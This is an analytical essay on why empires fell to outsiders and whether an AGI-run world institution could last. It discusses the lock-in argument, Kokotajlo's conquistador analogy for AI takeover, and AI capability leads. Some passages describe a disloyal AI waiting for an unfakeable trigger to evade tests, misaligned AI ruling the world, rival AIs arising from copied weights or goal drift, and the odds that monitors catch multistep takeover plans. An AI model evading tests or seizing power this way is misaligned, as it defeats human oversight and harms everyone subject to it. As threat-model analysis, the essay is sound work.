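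Hoffman thinks fast improvement required four things: frequent wars, heavy spending on them, a preference for gunpowder over older weapons, and few obstacles to copying other people's inventions. According to a review in the journal Insight Turkey, only Western Europe had all four without interruption from 1400. China fought often, but mostly against nomads, which left less money for navies. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review on the economic history site EH.net, adds that China fell behind because it collected little in taxes and did not invest consistently in gunpowder weapons. In Ko and colleagues' model, low taxes helped China's population grow. Hoffman's explanation also resembles Andrade's view that the Qing lost their edge during a long peace.

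The political scientist J. C. Sharman disagrees about the timing, arguing in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the nineteenth century. They fought in Europe with large, drilled armies but rarely sent such armies overseas. Small expeditions, many of them private, relied on local allies and deferred to strong rulers on land, who often cared little about the sea. The Ottomans, the Mughals and the Qing were also expanding during these centuries. When the East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it had to pay a fine and beg the emperor's pardon.

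Hoffman does not think guns alone are enough. He told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence," but those people could still need a great deal of help. A review for H-France reports that he finds both disease and gunpowder technology insufficient as explanations, and looks to Europe's political history for the reason it kept improving its weapons.

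The evidence from Mexico favors Sharman, since Spanish weapons were not enough to hold Tenochtitlan in 1520. Hoffman's account fits the Opium War of 1840 much better, but Sharman agrees that Europeans were stronger in that century. The two mainly disagree about Asia between roughly 1500 and 1800. Large unified empires there did well against the Europeans who came, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unity soon made them easy to conquer.

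The Americas also show that rivalry alone is not enough. Tlaxcala and the Mexica fought a long war, but neither side gained steel, horses or ocean-going ships from it.

### Peoples without a capital, and kings who kept theirs

The Spaniards took the Aztec and Inca empires quickly but did much worse against some divided peoples. The Maya of Yucatán had no common ruler, and the Spaniards needed about twenty years to control the north of the peninsula after Francisco de Montejo began its conquest in 1527. In 1525 Cortés passed through the country of the Itza Maya, in the forests to the south, but the Spaniards did not take their island capital, Nojpetén, until 1697.

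The Itza had a king and a capital, so they were not stateless. Their distance from any Spanish town probably protected them more than their political system did. When the Spaniards finally built a road and launched a galley on the lake, they took Nojpetén in a day.

The Mapuche of southern Chile are a better example of resistance without a center. They chose leaders for particular campaigns, and the death or capture of one did not oblige the others to surrender. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and over the next few years they drove the Spaniards from their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a border in 1641, and the Chilean army completed the conquest only in the 1880s. Ko and colleagues quote the historian Owen Lattimore on the steppe nomads, who had an "indefinite margin of retreat" because they had no cities for an enemy to take. This was largely true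 of the Mapuche too. Spain also had less to gain in Chile than in Peru, so it didn't try as hard.

Many divided peoples fell quickly, though. The Taíno of Hispaniola, in the Caribbean, had several chiefs and no common ruler, and the Spaniards subdued the island within about a dozen years of settling there. Koyama and colleagues describe other cases in their draft. Rome conquered the tribes of Gaul in the 50s BC, and the Gauls united under Vercingetorix too late to stop it. Kievan Rus' had split into about a dozen principalities by the time the Mongols invaded in the thirteenth century, and one historian quoted in the draft blames the defeat on this lack of unity more than on poor armies. The Vikings overran three Anglo-Saxon kingdoms in the ninth century, and Wessex survived partly because it was the furthest away.

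Britain's conquest of India, which followed the breakup of Mughal power, is probably the most important example. The East India Company could play rulers against each other and hire Indian soldiers to fight Indian states. Cortés had done essentially the same in Mexico, on a smaller scale and over a much shorter period. The conquest also gave Britain troops that it sent to China in 1840.

A few centralized states kept their independence. Siam (now Thailand) signed an unequal treaty with Britain in 1855, but its kings remained in power and replaced hereditary provincial lords with appointed officials. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its claims east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed to leave the center of the country alone, because both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Burma and Vietnam also had kings and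 courts, but lost their independence in the 1880s. Siam's reforms helped, but its position between two rival empires probably helped more.

Ethiopia faced one European invasion while divided and another while largely united. In 1868 a British expedition marched inland against the emperor Tewodros II, who had alienated most of the regional lords. One of them, the ruler of Tigray, gave the British supplies and safe passage. The British defeated the emperor's remaining army, and he killed himself. In 1896 Menelik II met an Italian invasion with perhaps 100,000 men, brought by lords from across the country, and routed an army of under 20,000 at Adwa. He had also bought large numbers of modern rifles, some from the Italians, so unity was not the only reason he won. But without the lords he would have had only a fraction of that army.

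Ethiopia was also rather loosely unified in 1896, since its lords commanded their own troops. Menelik's empire was closer to the hegemonic end of the scale, like that of the Mexica, but his lords fought for him, while Tlaxcala and the Totonacs had fought for the Spanish. How far a center controls its provinces may therefore matter less than which side the provinces take when someone offers them a choice.

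### Four empires that lost

All four orders in the table lost to outsiders or because of them, and it is hard to learn why states lose by studying only the ones that lost. Suppose that 100 states met European invaders, 80 of them unified and 20 divided, and that three quarters of each group fell. A historian who looked only at the 75 fallen states would find that 60 of them, or 80%, had been unified. Unity would seem to make states easier to bring down, even though unified and divided states fell at the same rate.

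It is unknown how often outsiders brought down unified empires compared with divided regions, and the known cases are probably skewed toward empires. An empire's fall has a date and a famous last ruler, so it is remembered more widely than the dozens of small wars in which a divided region falls. Wealth also complicates the comparison, because large states tended to have the gold, silver and trade that attracted outsiders. Cortés and Pizarro headed for Tenochtitlan and Cuzco because they had heard about the riches there. A poor, divided people might seem resilient because outsiders left them alone for centuries.

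A fair test would start with every state and people that a foreign power tried to subdue, including those that survived. It would record how unified each was before the foreigners arrived, how rich and remote it was, what the foreigners wanted and how long it kept its independence. This would still involve hard judgments, since a country can be united in one decade and divided in another, as Ethiopia's two wars show. Ko and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting every decade of Chinese history. But they are explaining why China united, and their results offer little evidence on whether a united China was more likely to lose a war.

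The selection problem is much less serious for the question of how unity affected a fall once it had begun, because a historian can follow that step by step within each case. Examples are Atahualpa's idle armies, the court that signed for all of China, and the towns that joined Cortés one by one. Unity made it easier for an outsider to take a whole country by controlling its center, while weak control over the provinces made it easier to recruit an army there.

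## The argument that a planet-wide singleton has no outside

A government that ruled the whole planet would have no outsiders at first, because everyone on Earth would be its subject. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use this as part of their argument that such a government could last for millions of years with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument does not rely on superintelligence. They argue that such a long-lasting government is feasible but say much less about how likely it is.

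### Five premises and a conclusion

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments have fallen or changed course because of foreign intervention, the aging and death of their leaders, new technologies and ways of life that favored new values, and revolt.
2. If one institution dominated the whole world, no foreign power could intervene.
3. With AGI, people could record an institution's goals exactly and build loyal AI agents to pursue them. These agents would not age, and the institution could copy them as often as it liked.
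4. With enough loyal agents, the institution would not need anyone who might rebel, and it could watch everyone who might. It could also keep dangerous technology out of their hands.
5. Natural disasters that could destroy every copy across the planet are extremely rare.
6. Therefore, an institution that dominated the world and wanted to keep its power could probably do so for at least millions of years.

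Finnveden and colleagues call this a *dominant institution*. It has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of loyal AI agents, and tries to keep power for as long as possible. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which important features of the long-term future are very unlikely to change.

Two of their examples of foreign intervention are invasions, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec Empire after about a century. The other two involved no invasion. Citing Jared Diamond, they write that Japan had almost given up guns but went back to them after Perry's ships arrived in 1853. They also argue, following the economist Bryan Caplan, that Soviet Communist Party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier."

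They think a dominant institution could stop rival AIs and unauthorized space colonies, but that alien civilizations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that affect the whole universe could limit how long it lasts. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

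An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years could face a risk of collapse of no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century. For a trillion years, the limit is about 1 in 14 billion. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters give humanity about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of extinction or permanent collapse, which would be too high for the million-year target. They expect AI to be much sturdier, because biological pathogens could not infect it and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun for a few years.

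### Loyal copies

The historical cases mostly support the list of causes in the first premise, but the causes rarely worked alone. Pizarro arrived after a war of succession, Cortés recruited discontented subjects, and Perry's visit set off a struggle that Japanese lords finished. An institution that had solved its problems with succession and revolt would therefore also be harder for an outsider to bring down. Removing outsiders alone would protect it less. The Taiping Rebellion, for example, came much closer to ending the Qing than the British had in 1842.

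It is unclear how much difference immortal rulers would make. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then unpublished, estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since many dictators lose power before they die, while Stalin and Mao died in office and their successors changed course.

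Loyalty matters more. If the founders of an institution wanted to ban weapons of mass destruction forever, they could store that goal as one or more AI minds that understand what the ban is for. They could keep the copies identical with error correction, which lets computers detect and repair damaged data. When a hard case came up, the institution would start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their judgments. It would often reset the agents that did its everyday work, and copies that had seen less information would supervise them.

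Voting among copies is very effective against random mistakes. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of judging wrongly, independently of the others, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. But voting doesn't help when an argument sways every copy in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments and, in the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

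A disloyal AI might also pass every test by waiting for a signal that its testers cannot fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise an AI closely whenever it received such an input, or examine the AI's internal computations for signs of a plan. Finnveden and colleagues say they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift, and they are less sure of this part of their argument than of the rest.

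Whether the institution could watch every human would depend on cost. They estimate that in 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Assigning one AI to watch each person around the clock would then have cost about $88,000 per person per year, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. They report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost would be about $117 trillion at the slow rate and $2.3 trillion at the fast rate. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they doubt that the institution would need such close surveillance, since controlling very destructive weapons and unauthorized space travel might be enough.

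Their main doubt about military threats concerns hacking. If one institution controlled everything, a single attack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would avoid. A hacker who took over the chain of command might be in Pizarro's position after he captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca, when the Inca administration still carried out its ruler's orders. Agents that could check an order against many stored copies of the original goals would have some protection, which the Inca towns that sent gold to Atahualpa's captors lacked. But identical agents would share the same weaknesses.

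### What the argument takes for granted

No outsider could bring down a singleton as Bostrom defines it, but only because his definition rules this out. Finnveden and colleagues mostly avoid building their conclusion into a definition. They define a dominant institution by its power, agents and aims, and then argue that these would let it last. But they rule out mutiny by assuming that the agents are loyal, so their argument depends on whether anyone could build such agents.

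They also start from an institution that is already dominant. In November 1532 Atahualpa had just defeated his brother and could reasonably have believed that he had no serious rival. A planet-wide institution would know more than he did, since Earth has no undiscovered continents, but it would first have to become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, and they consider reaching that agreement a much larger obstacle than the expense. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a regime trying to lock itself in by force would face serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

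The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical too. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that some organization would probably use AGI to take over the world and freeze its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality alone is far from enough for either a takeover or stable values. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer. An institution would not have to be perfectly stable at first, because it could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries.

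The hardest assumption to grant is that the institution has already solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, its values would only have to resemble those of the founders, and the institution could study each system slowly because it had no competitors to keep up with. But the institution would probably need loyal AI to win in the first place, when it still had competitors, and they might be less careful.

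Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. They do not discuss whether such rule would be stable, although it is one obvious way for the planet to get a single AI ruler. That ruler would have an alignment problem of its own, because it would need copies and successors that shared its goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain might come into conflict, since each would want its own happiness. Copies of an AI that cared mainly about its own survival could come into conflict in the same way.

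They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could do so while stagnating completely. Japan's history makes relying on stagnation look risky. Stagnation does no harm to a government that faces no outsiders, but it may be fatal if one appears, as the shogunate learned when it had nothing to match Perry's ships. An institution that worried about outsiders would have to keep improving its technology and accept a greater risk that its agents' goals would change.

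### Threats that nobody could prevent

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether anything could meet Bostrom's definition. It defines an inevitable threat as one that an agency may be able to delay but that will eliminate it whatever it does. A *universal* inevitable threat would eliminate every possible agency in this way.

The most likely example of a threat that no agency could prevent is the end of the universe. In the heat death, the universe reaches maximum disorder and nothing can process information. In the Big Rip, its expansion eventually tears everything apart, down to elementary particles. Another candidate is false vacuum decay. Space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if so, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. If even one of these threats is real and universal,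 no agency can prevent every threat, and a singleton as Bostrom literally defines it is impossible.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's wording, but he could easily fix it by limiting "threats" to those that some agency could have prevented. Finnveden and colleagues already treat the end of resources as a limit. The objection also has little to do with outsiders, because an attack cannot be a universal inevitable threat. It is not inevitable for the attacker, who could have decided not to attack.

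An attack can still be inevitable for the victim, as Camilla Townsend thinks the Spanish conquest was for the Mexica. A dominant institution could be in the same position if it met a much stronger power, however well it had dealt with its own subjects.

### Losing a standard of comparison

Caplan's main concern is totalitarian government. In extracts from his chapter on the subject, published on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and asks whether this was inherent in the system or an accident. He answers with what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it, but to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their belief.

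A world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no rivals to keep up with and no freer countries to envy. Caplan therefore sees danger in both technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement toward world government. A dominant institution in Finnveden and colleagues' sense would combine the two. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

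But the effects of foreign examples are less predictable than that. Chinese leaders also knew that other countries were richer, and after Mao's death they moved toward a market economy, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Comparison with the outside seems to have pushed both regimes to change but brought down only one. It probably matters more as a source of ideas and dissatisfaction than as a direct cause of collapse.

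A planet-wide government would also have no emigrants. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" against it. To stay secure, the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe might have to stop anyone from leaving for space without permission, since people who left could build a rival civilization.

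Meiji Japan, whose leaders came to power during a foreign crisis and then reformed the country, is a good example of the outside correction that Bostrom thinks a bad singleton would lack. But outsiders rarely come to help the people they reach, as the Tlaxcalans learned when they became subjects of Spain. Having no outside would be a serious loss for people under a terrible world government, but it could easily be a gain for people under a tolerable one.

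### Decay with nothing to replace it

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries about a less dramatic failure. He observes that some systems improve with time while others decay, and large software programs are his clearest example of decay. As programmers add features and adapt the code to new machines, its parts come to depend on one another in more complicated ways. Each change takes more work than the last, until somebody discards the program and writes a new one. Legal systems also become harder to change, though a ruler occasionally simplifies them, as Justinian did with Roman law.

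Hanson sees a pattern in which individual organisms, firms and empires decay, while whole biospheres and competitive industries keep improving because new members replace old ones. He asks whether a world government might be like a single aging firm in an industry with no other firms. His evidence is mixed. For example, older firms grow more slowly, but a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. He later added a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he reads as evidence that ancient states decayed with time.

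Error correction would not prevent this kind of decay, because it stops accidental changes to data, while software usually decays through deliberate changes that each seem reasonable. An AI institution could avoid the problem by never changing, but it would then stagnate. It could also rewrite itself from scratch now and then, with fresh copies of its original minds to judge the result, and AI programmers might be able to do this with few resources. Human organizations usually replace a bad system with one that already works somewhere else, but a world government would have to test its replacement on itself.

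More competent government might even make things worse. Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak government may have been a big reason for past competition, and that competition kept cultures from drifting into dysfunction. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world government run by futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by betting on which ones will best achieve agreed goals. This government aims to preserve itself and please its residents, and it might be very good at preventing rivals while its population dwindled comfortably to nothing. At least until then, it would meet every criterion for stability that Finnveden and colleagues set.

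One reply is that a singleton could preserve competition within itself. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies and regional diversity. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* imagines a coordinating body above smaller states that compete fiercely, ideally only in economics, culture and athletics. People could then move between states, and a failing state could copy a successful one. This would restore much of what Caplan and the Cato Institute fear losing, but only as long as the government at the top wanted to keep it.

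Competition that could correct the government at the top is much harder to arrange. The domains of Tokugawa Japan were diverse, and two of them eventually overthrew the shogunate and supplied the country's new leaders. A Tang emperor gave his frontier generals enough power to be useful, which was also enough for one of them to revolt. A dominant institution would watch for such revolts, so it would probably let its member states compete in everything except the means to replace it.

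Elections could be a way around this. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let its people change the system by voting. They suggest it might be good to build one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as votes or moral reflection. The founders would have to get the voting rules right, because nobody outside could help if the rules went wrong.

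## A rival AI as the outsider

A government of the whole planet would have no foreign neighbors, but another AI on Earth could stay out of its control or slip out of it. That AI would be an outsider in the same sense as Spain or Britain. It could come about in at least four ways:

- A competing project holds out. A company or state never joins the new order, much as Tlaxcala stayed independent while the Mexica ruled the land around it.
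- Someone keeps a copy of the ruling AI's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often change its goals by training it further.
- Part of the ruling system drifts away from the original goals and stops obeying, as the frontier general An Lushan did under the Tang.
- A group builds a new system in secret.

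These rivals would start with very different resources. A holdout would have its own computers and perhaps an army. A part that had drifted would control whatever the institution had trusted it with. Someone with copied weights would have a capable AI but perhaps nowhere to run it, and secret builders would have to stay small to avoid notice. Most of these rivals would be far weaker than the ruler at first, so the threat they pose depends largely on whether a small force can take over a much larger world.

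### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his earlier posts, that a newcomer with few resources can sometimes defeat much stronger powers. He was answering people who reason that a new AI will start in some lab with very little money, so it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés and Pizarro brought down empires without such abilities.

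His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized Indian Ocean ports, including Goa and Malacca, in the early sixteenth century. All three men had a tiny share of the resources of the regions they attacked, and Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. They also fought their own side. Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival, and his enemies at home eventually had him demoted.

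Kokotajlo thinks technology was essential to the conquistadors' success but only moderately better than what they faced. The Spaniards mostly fought with swords, and their guns took about two minutes to reload. He also credits their strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he traces to experience. Spaniards and Portuguese had been invading unfamiliar places for decades, while the Mexica and the Incas had never met anyone like them. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

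He is probably right about that, but perhaps for a different reason. Other towns might have feared that five hundred Totonacs in steel armor would become the next Mexica. The Spaniards may have been easier to join because they had no history with these towns.

In the talk, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A conqueror can win one small victory, gain allies, use them in the next battle, and turn some defeated enemies into allies too. This matches what happened in Mexico, where nearly all of Cortés's army was Mesoamerican by the end.

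Growth of this kind has a threshold, which a conqueror passes when each victory leaves its force larger, after it has replaced its losses and garrisoned what it took. If each victory left the force a fifth larger, thirteen victories would make it more than ten times as large. If each left it a fifth smaller, thirteen would reduce it to about 5% of its original size. In the discussion after the talk, one commenter compared conquest to an epidemic. Once a conqueror is past the threshold, the size of the final empire depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer, and much less on the conqueror's original advantage.

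Another commenter asked why, in that case, nobody has ever conquered the whole world. One reason is that distance and language differences make large empires harder to hold. The Mongols ruled about 110 million people at their peak and split in a war of succession within a generation. An AI that could copy itself would have less trouble with language or succession, so these obstacles might not stop it from conquering the world.

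### Disease, armor and ports

The main objection in the comments on the original argument was that disease had destroyed the American empires. If epidemics killed nine tenths of the people, the conquests show very little about what a small force can do to a healthy society. The critic pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans could not overwhelm them with weapons alone.

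Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a 90% loss would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. Beating an enemy 1,000 times one's size, he argued, is nearly as surprising as beating one 10,000 times one's size. The critic disagreed, saying that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people has also lost its chain of command and may have far less than a tenth of its former strength.

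The evidence mostly favors Kokotajlo. Smallpox reached Mexico too late to explain Cortés's first alliances and killed far fewer than nine tenths of the people during the war, and it may not have reached Peru before Pizarro. Kokotajlo once added the caveat that his conclusion held only "in times of chaos & disruption," then withdrew it after reading several histories. He might have done better to keep it, because Cortés and Pizarro both needed disorder or discontent, even though neither needed a plague. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war, and Cortés found a region full of people who hated the Mexica.

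A listener at the talk suggested that the Spaniards' metal armor was close to a godlike power, since Aztec weapons could hardly get through it. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped it for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly wiped out more than once.

However, he may understate the technological gap. Horses, steel and ocean-going ships were new to the Americas but old in Europe and Asia. An ancient Roman army that had somehow crossed the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages. Spain was thus more than a thousand years ahead in some kinds of equipment, which seems like more than a modest lead, even if each piece was only somewhat better.

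The other objection concerns Albuquerque, who took trading ports rather than conquering civilizations. Kokotajlo sees little difference, because Albuquerque was badly outnumbered too, and Malacca was a city-state with a much larger army than his. But the Portuguese were stronger mainly at sea. They could seize a harbor and control the shipping that passed it, while the large states inland carried on as before. Sharman describes this pattern in Asia before the nineteenth century. Albuquerque's career therefore supports the narrower claim that a small force with a clear advantage in one field can control whatever depends on that field.

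Robert Clive is a better third example. At Plassey in 1757 he had about 3,000 men of the East India Company against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, and he won largely because the enemy commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides. The Company soon controlled Bengal's taxes. Disease cannot explain this victory, which gave the Company a large inland territory.

Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that other conquerors of the period would have similar stories, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for successes will usually find some. Albuquerque also had failures, such as his attempt to take Aden in 1513. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Any count of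 cases should also include the Mapuche and the Maya, who held out much longer than the Aztecs and Incas.

The conquistadors' victories show that a small force can sometimes win without overwhelming superiority, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because nobody has counted the attempts.

### Conquistador or emperor

The analogy can work in two directions. Kokotajlo compares the new AI to Cortés and today's human states to the Mexica and their neighbors. He doubts that an AI takeover would be mostly military, and imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them until the advisers are the real rulers. The human world is easy to divide in this way because it has about 200 states, many of them hostile to one another, and any of them might accept help from a powerful new AI.

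One could also compare an AI singleton to the Aztec or Inca Empire, and a newer AI to the conquistadors. If a modest lead is enough to take over the world, a singleton that gained power this way could lose it to a rival that gained a modest lead over it. Someone who uses the conquistadors to show that an AI could take over should therefore be cautious about claiming that its rule would last. Conversely, anyone who thinks a ruling AI would be secure against small newcomers has to explain why existing governments, with their armies and police, would be less secure.

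Cortés needed subjects who disliked their rulers and had armies of their own. A dominant institution run by loyal AI agents would have unhappy human subjects, perhaps billions of them, but they would have no means of fighting for a newcomer. Pizarro's method of seizing the center and giving orders through it would be a more serious danger, but an established ruler would know from its own takeover that AIs can take over the world. Atahualpa had no such example when he entered the square at Cajamarca.

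Experience alone might not be enough. Japan's shogunate fell fourteen years after its treaty with Perry. A comment on Kokotajlo's original argument mistakenly claimed that Japan modernized without a change of regime, and said it avoided the fate of Mexico and Peru because Dutch reports had kept it well informed.

A rival AI would also lack the protection that the ocean gave Spain. The Mexica could not attack Spain, and Spain could keep sending ships. A rival AI would run on computers somewhere on Earth, where the ruler could cut the power or bomb the building. It would have to hide, spread copies across many places, or find a state willing to shelter it. If it survived long enough to make copies, it could gain something like Spain's steady reinforcements.

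### How large is a lead?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on how far ahead one AI can get. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, and that a follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The follower is then *L/d* doublings behind, so:

Leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(L/d)

If ability doubles every six months and the leader is a year ahead, the leader's ability is 2² = 4 times the follower's.

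A reasonable current figure for *d* comes from the time horizon, a measure of progress used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revised its estimates of the horizon's doubling time, and one member, Eli Lifland, put it at 4.5 months.

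One of several measurements of *L* comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. The comparison is noisy. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, but their margins of error overlap.

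The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put its lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

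AI models rarely lead for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models typically held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. The longest stay since then was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

The table applies the formula to these gaps. The last column shows the results if progress sped up until ability doubled every month.

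| Gap | Length | Factor if ability doubles every 4.5 months | Factor if it doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical stay at the top of the index | 7 weeks | 1.3 | 3 |
| Open-weight lag, overall | 4 months | 1.9 | 16 |
| Open-weight lag, cyber | 6–7 months | 2.5–2.9 | 64–128 |
| GPT-4's stay at the top | 12 months | 6.3 | 4,096 |

At the current pace, a four-month lead is small. If the follower can handle tasks that take a person ten hours, the leader can handle tasks that take about 19. Being ten times ahead would require a 15-month lead, which no company has had on Epoch's index for years.

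If AI speeds up its own development, the same four-month lag could become overwhelming. But the last column keeps the lag at four months while everything else accelerates. If followers learn mainly by copying, and AI helps them copy faster, the lag could shrink along with the doubling time, and the factor would hardly change.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already taken on the view that gradual progress would keep any single project from winning the world. According to that view, there will always be others only slightly behind, and they will form coalitions against the leader. He later concluded that one of his main arguments was seriously flawed, and published an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA, a decisive strategic advantage, means enough of an advantage to take over the world.)

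The argument that weaker AIs could form a coalition against the leader is fairly strong at today's leads. If power were proportional to ability, two followers four months behind could together outweigh the leader. If ability doubled every month, it would take sixteen such followers to match it. The followers would also have to cooperate, and in Mexico most of the weaker powers eventually joined the Spanish newcomers instead.

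### A lead on a test and a lead in a war

These factors compare test results, and no simple rule converts them into military power. A model that handles tasks twice as long does not make its owner's army twice as strong. Winning a war also takes computers, electricity, factories, weapons and people who will follow orders. A follower with ten times as many computers could run ten times as many copies of a slightly weaker model, and might well be stronger.

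The measurements are also uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap is closer to eight months, and the factor rises from 1.9 to 3.4. But outside companies often run the open models for private tests, and faults in their setup may lower those models' scores. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects to using any single number for the gap, because it hides which abilities the models are catching up on. An AI could trail by seven months overall and still lead in the one skill that decides a conflict, as the Portuguese led in ships.

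A lead can also be larger than public releases suggest. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners of the American company Anthropic were using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Anyone who judged the leader only by its public models would have underestimated it. The Mexica made a similar mistake if they judged Spain by the men who had landed.

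A rival that is behind can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, despite a lag of half a year, had produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Breaking into a browser is a long way from overthrowing a world government, but a ruler who had to prevent every serious attack could not rely on a lead of a few months.

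### Could a singleton keep rivals from arising?

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could detect a serious attempt to overthrow it, because it would have enough loyal agents to watch everyone else. It would not have to notice every suspicious action, because such an attempt would probably take a long series of them. If the institution had a 10% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, a plan with fifty steps would go unnoticed about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The institution could also learn from each failure.

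This reasoning works best against rivals that are no smarter than the agents watching them. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an agent may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, so dangerous steps might look harmless. The institution might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning anything better than its own systems. They also consider an institution that relied on weaker AI because that AI's goals were more stable. It would have to limit everyone else to AI of the same level.

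A holdout AI project is the easiest rival to see and may be the hardest to remove. Finnveden and colleagues don't address this case because they assume an institution that is already dominant. If leads are as short as today's, the first project to reach that position would probably have competitors only weeks or months behind. It would have to absorb or disarm them quickly, before they could do the same to it. The Mexica surrounded Tlaxcala and expected to conquer it later, but the Spanish arrived first and Tlaxcala allied with them.

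Copied model weights are a different problem, which Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss. A file is much easier to hide than an army, and a copy made before the institution took power could sit on a disconnected disk for years. The institution would find the many chips needed to run the model easier to control than the file itself, but that control could weaken as hardware improved. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

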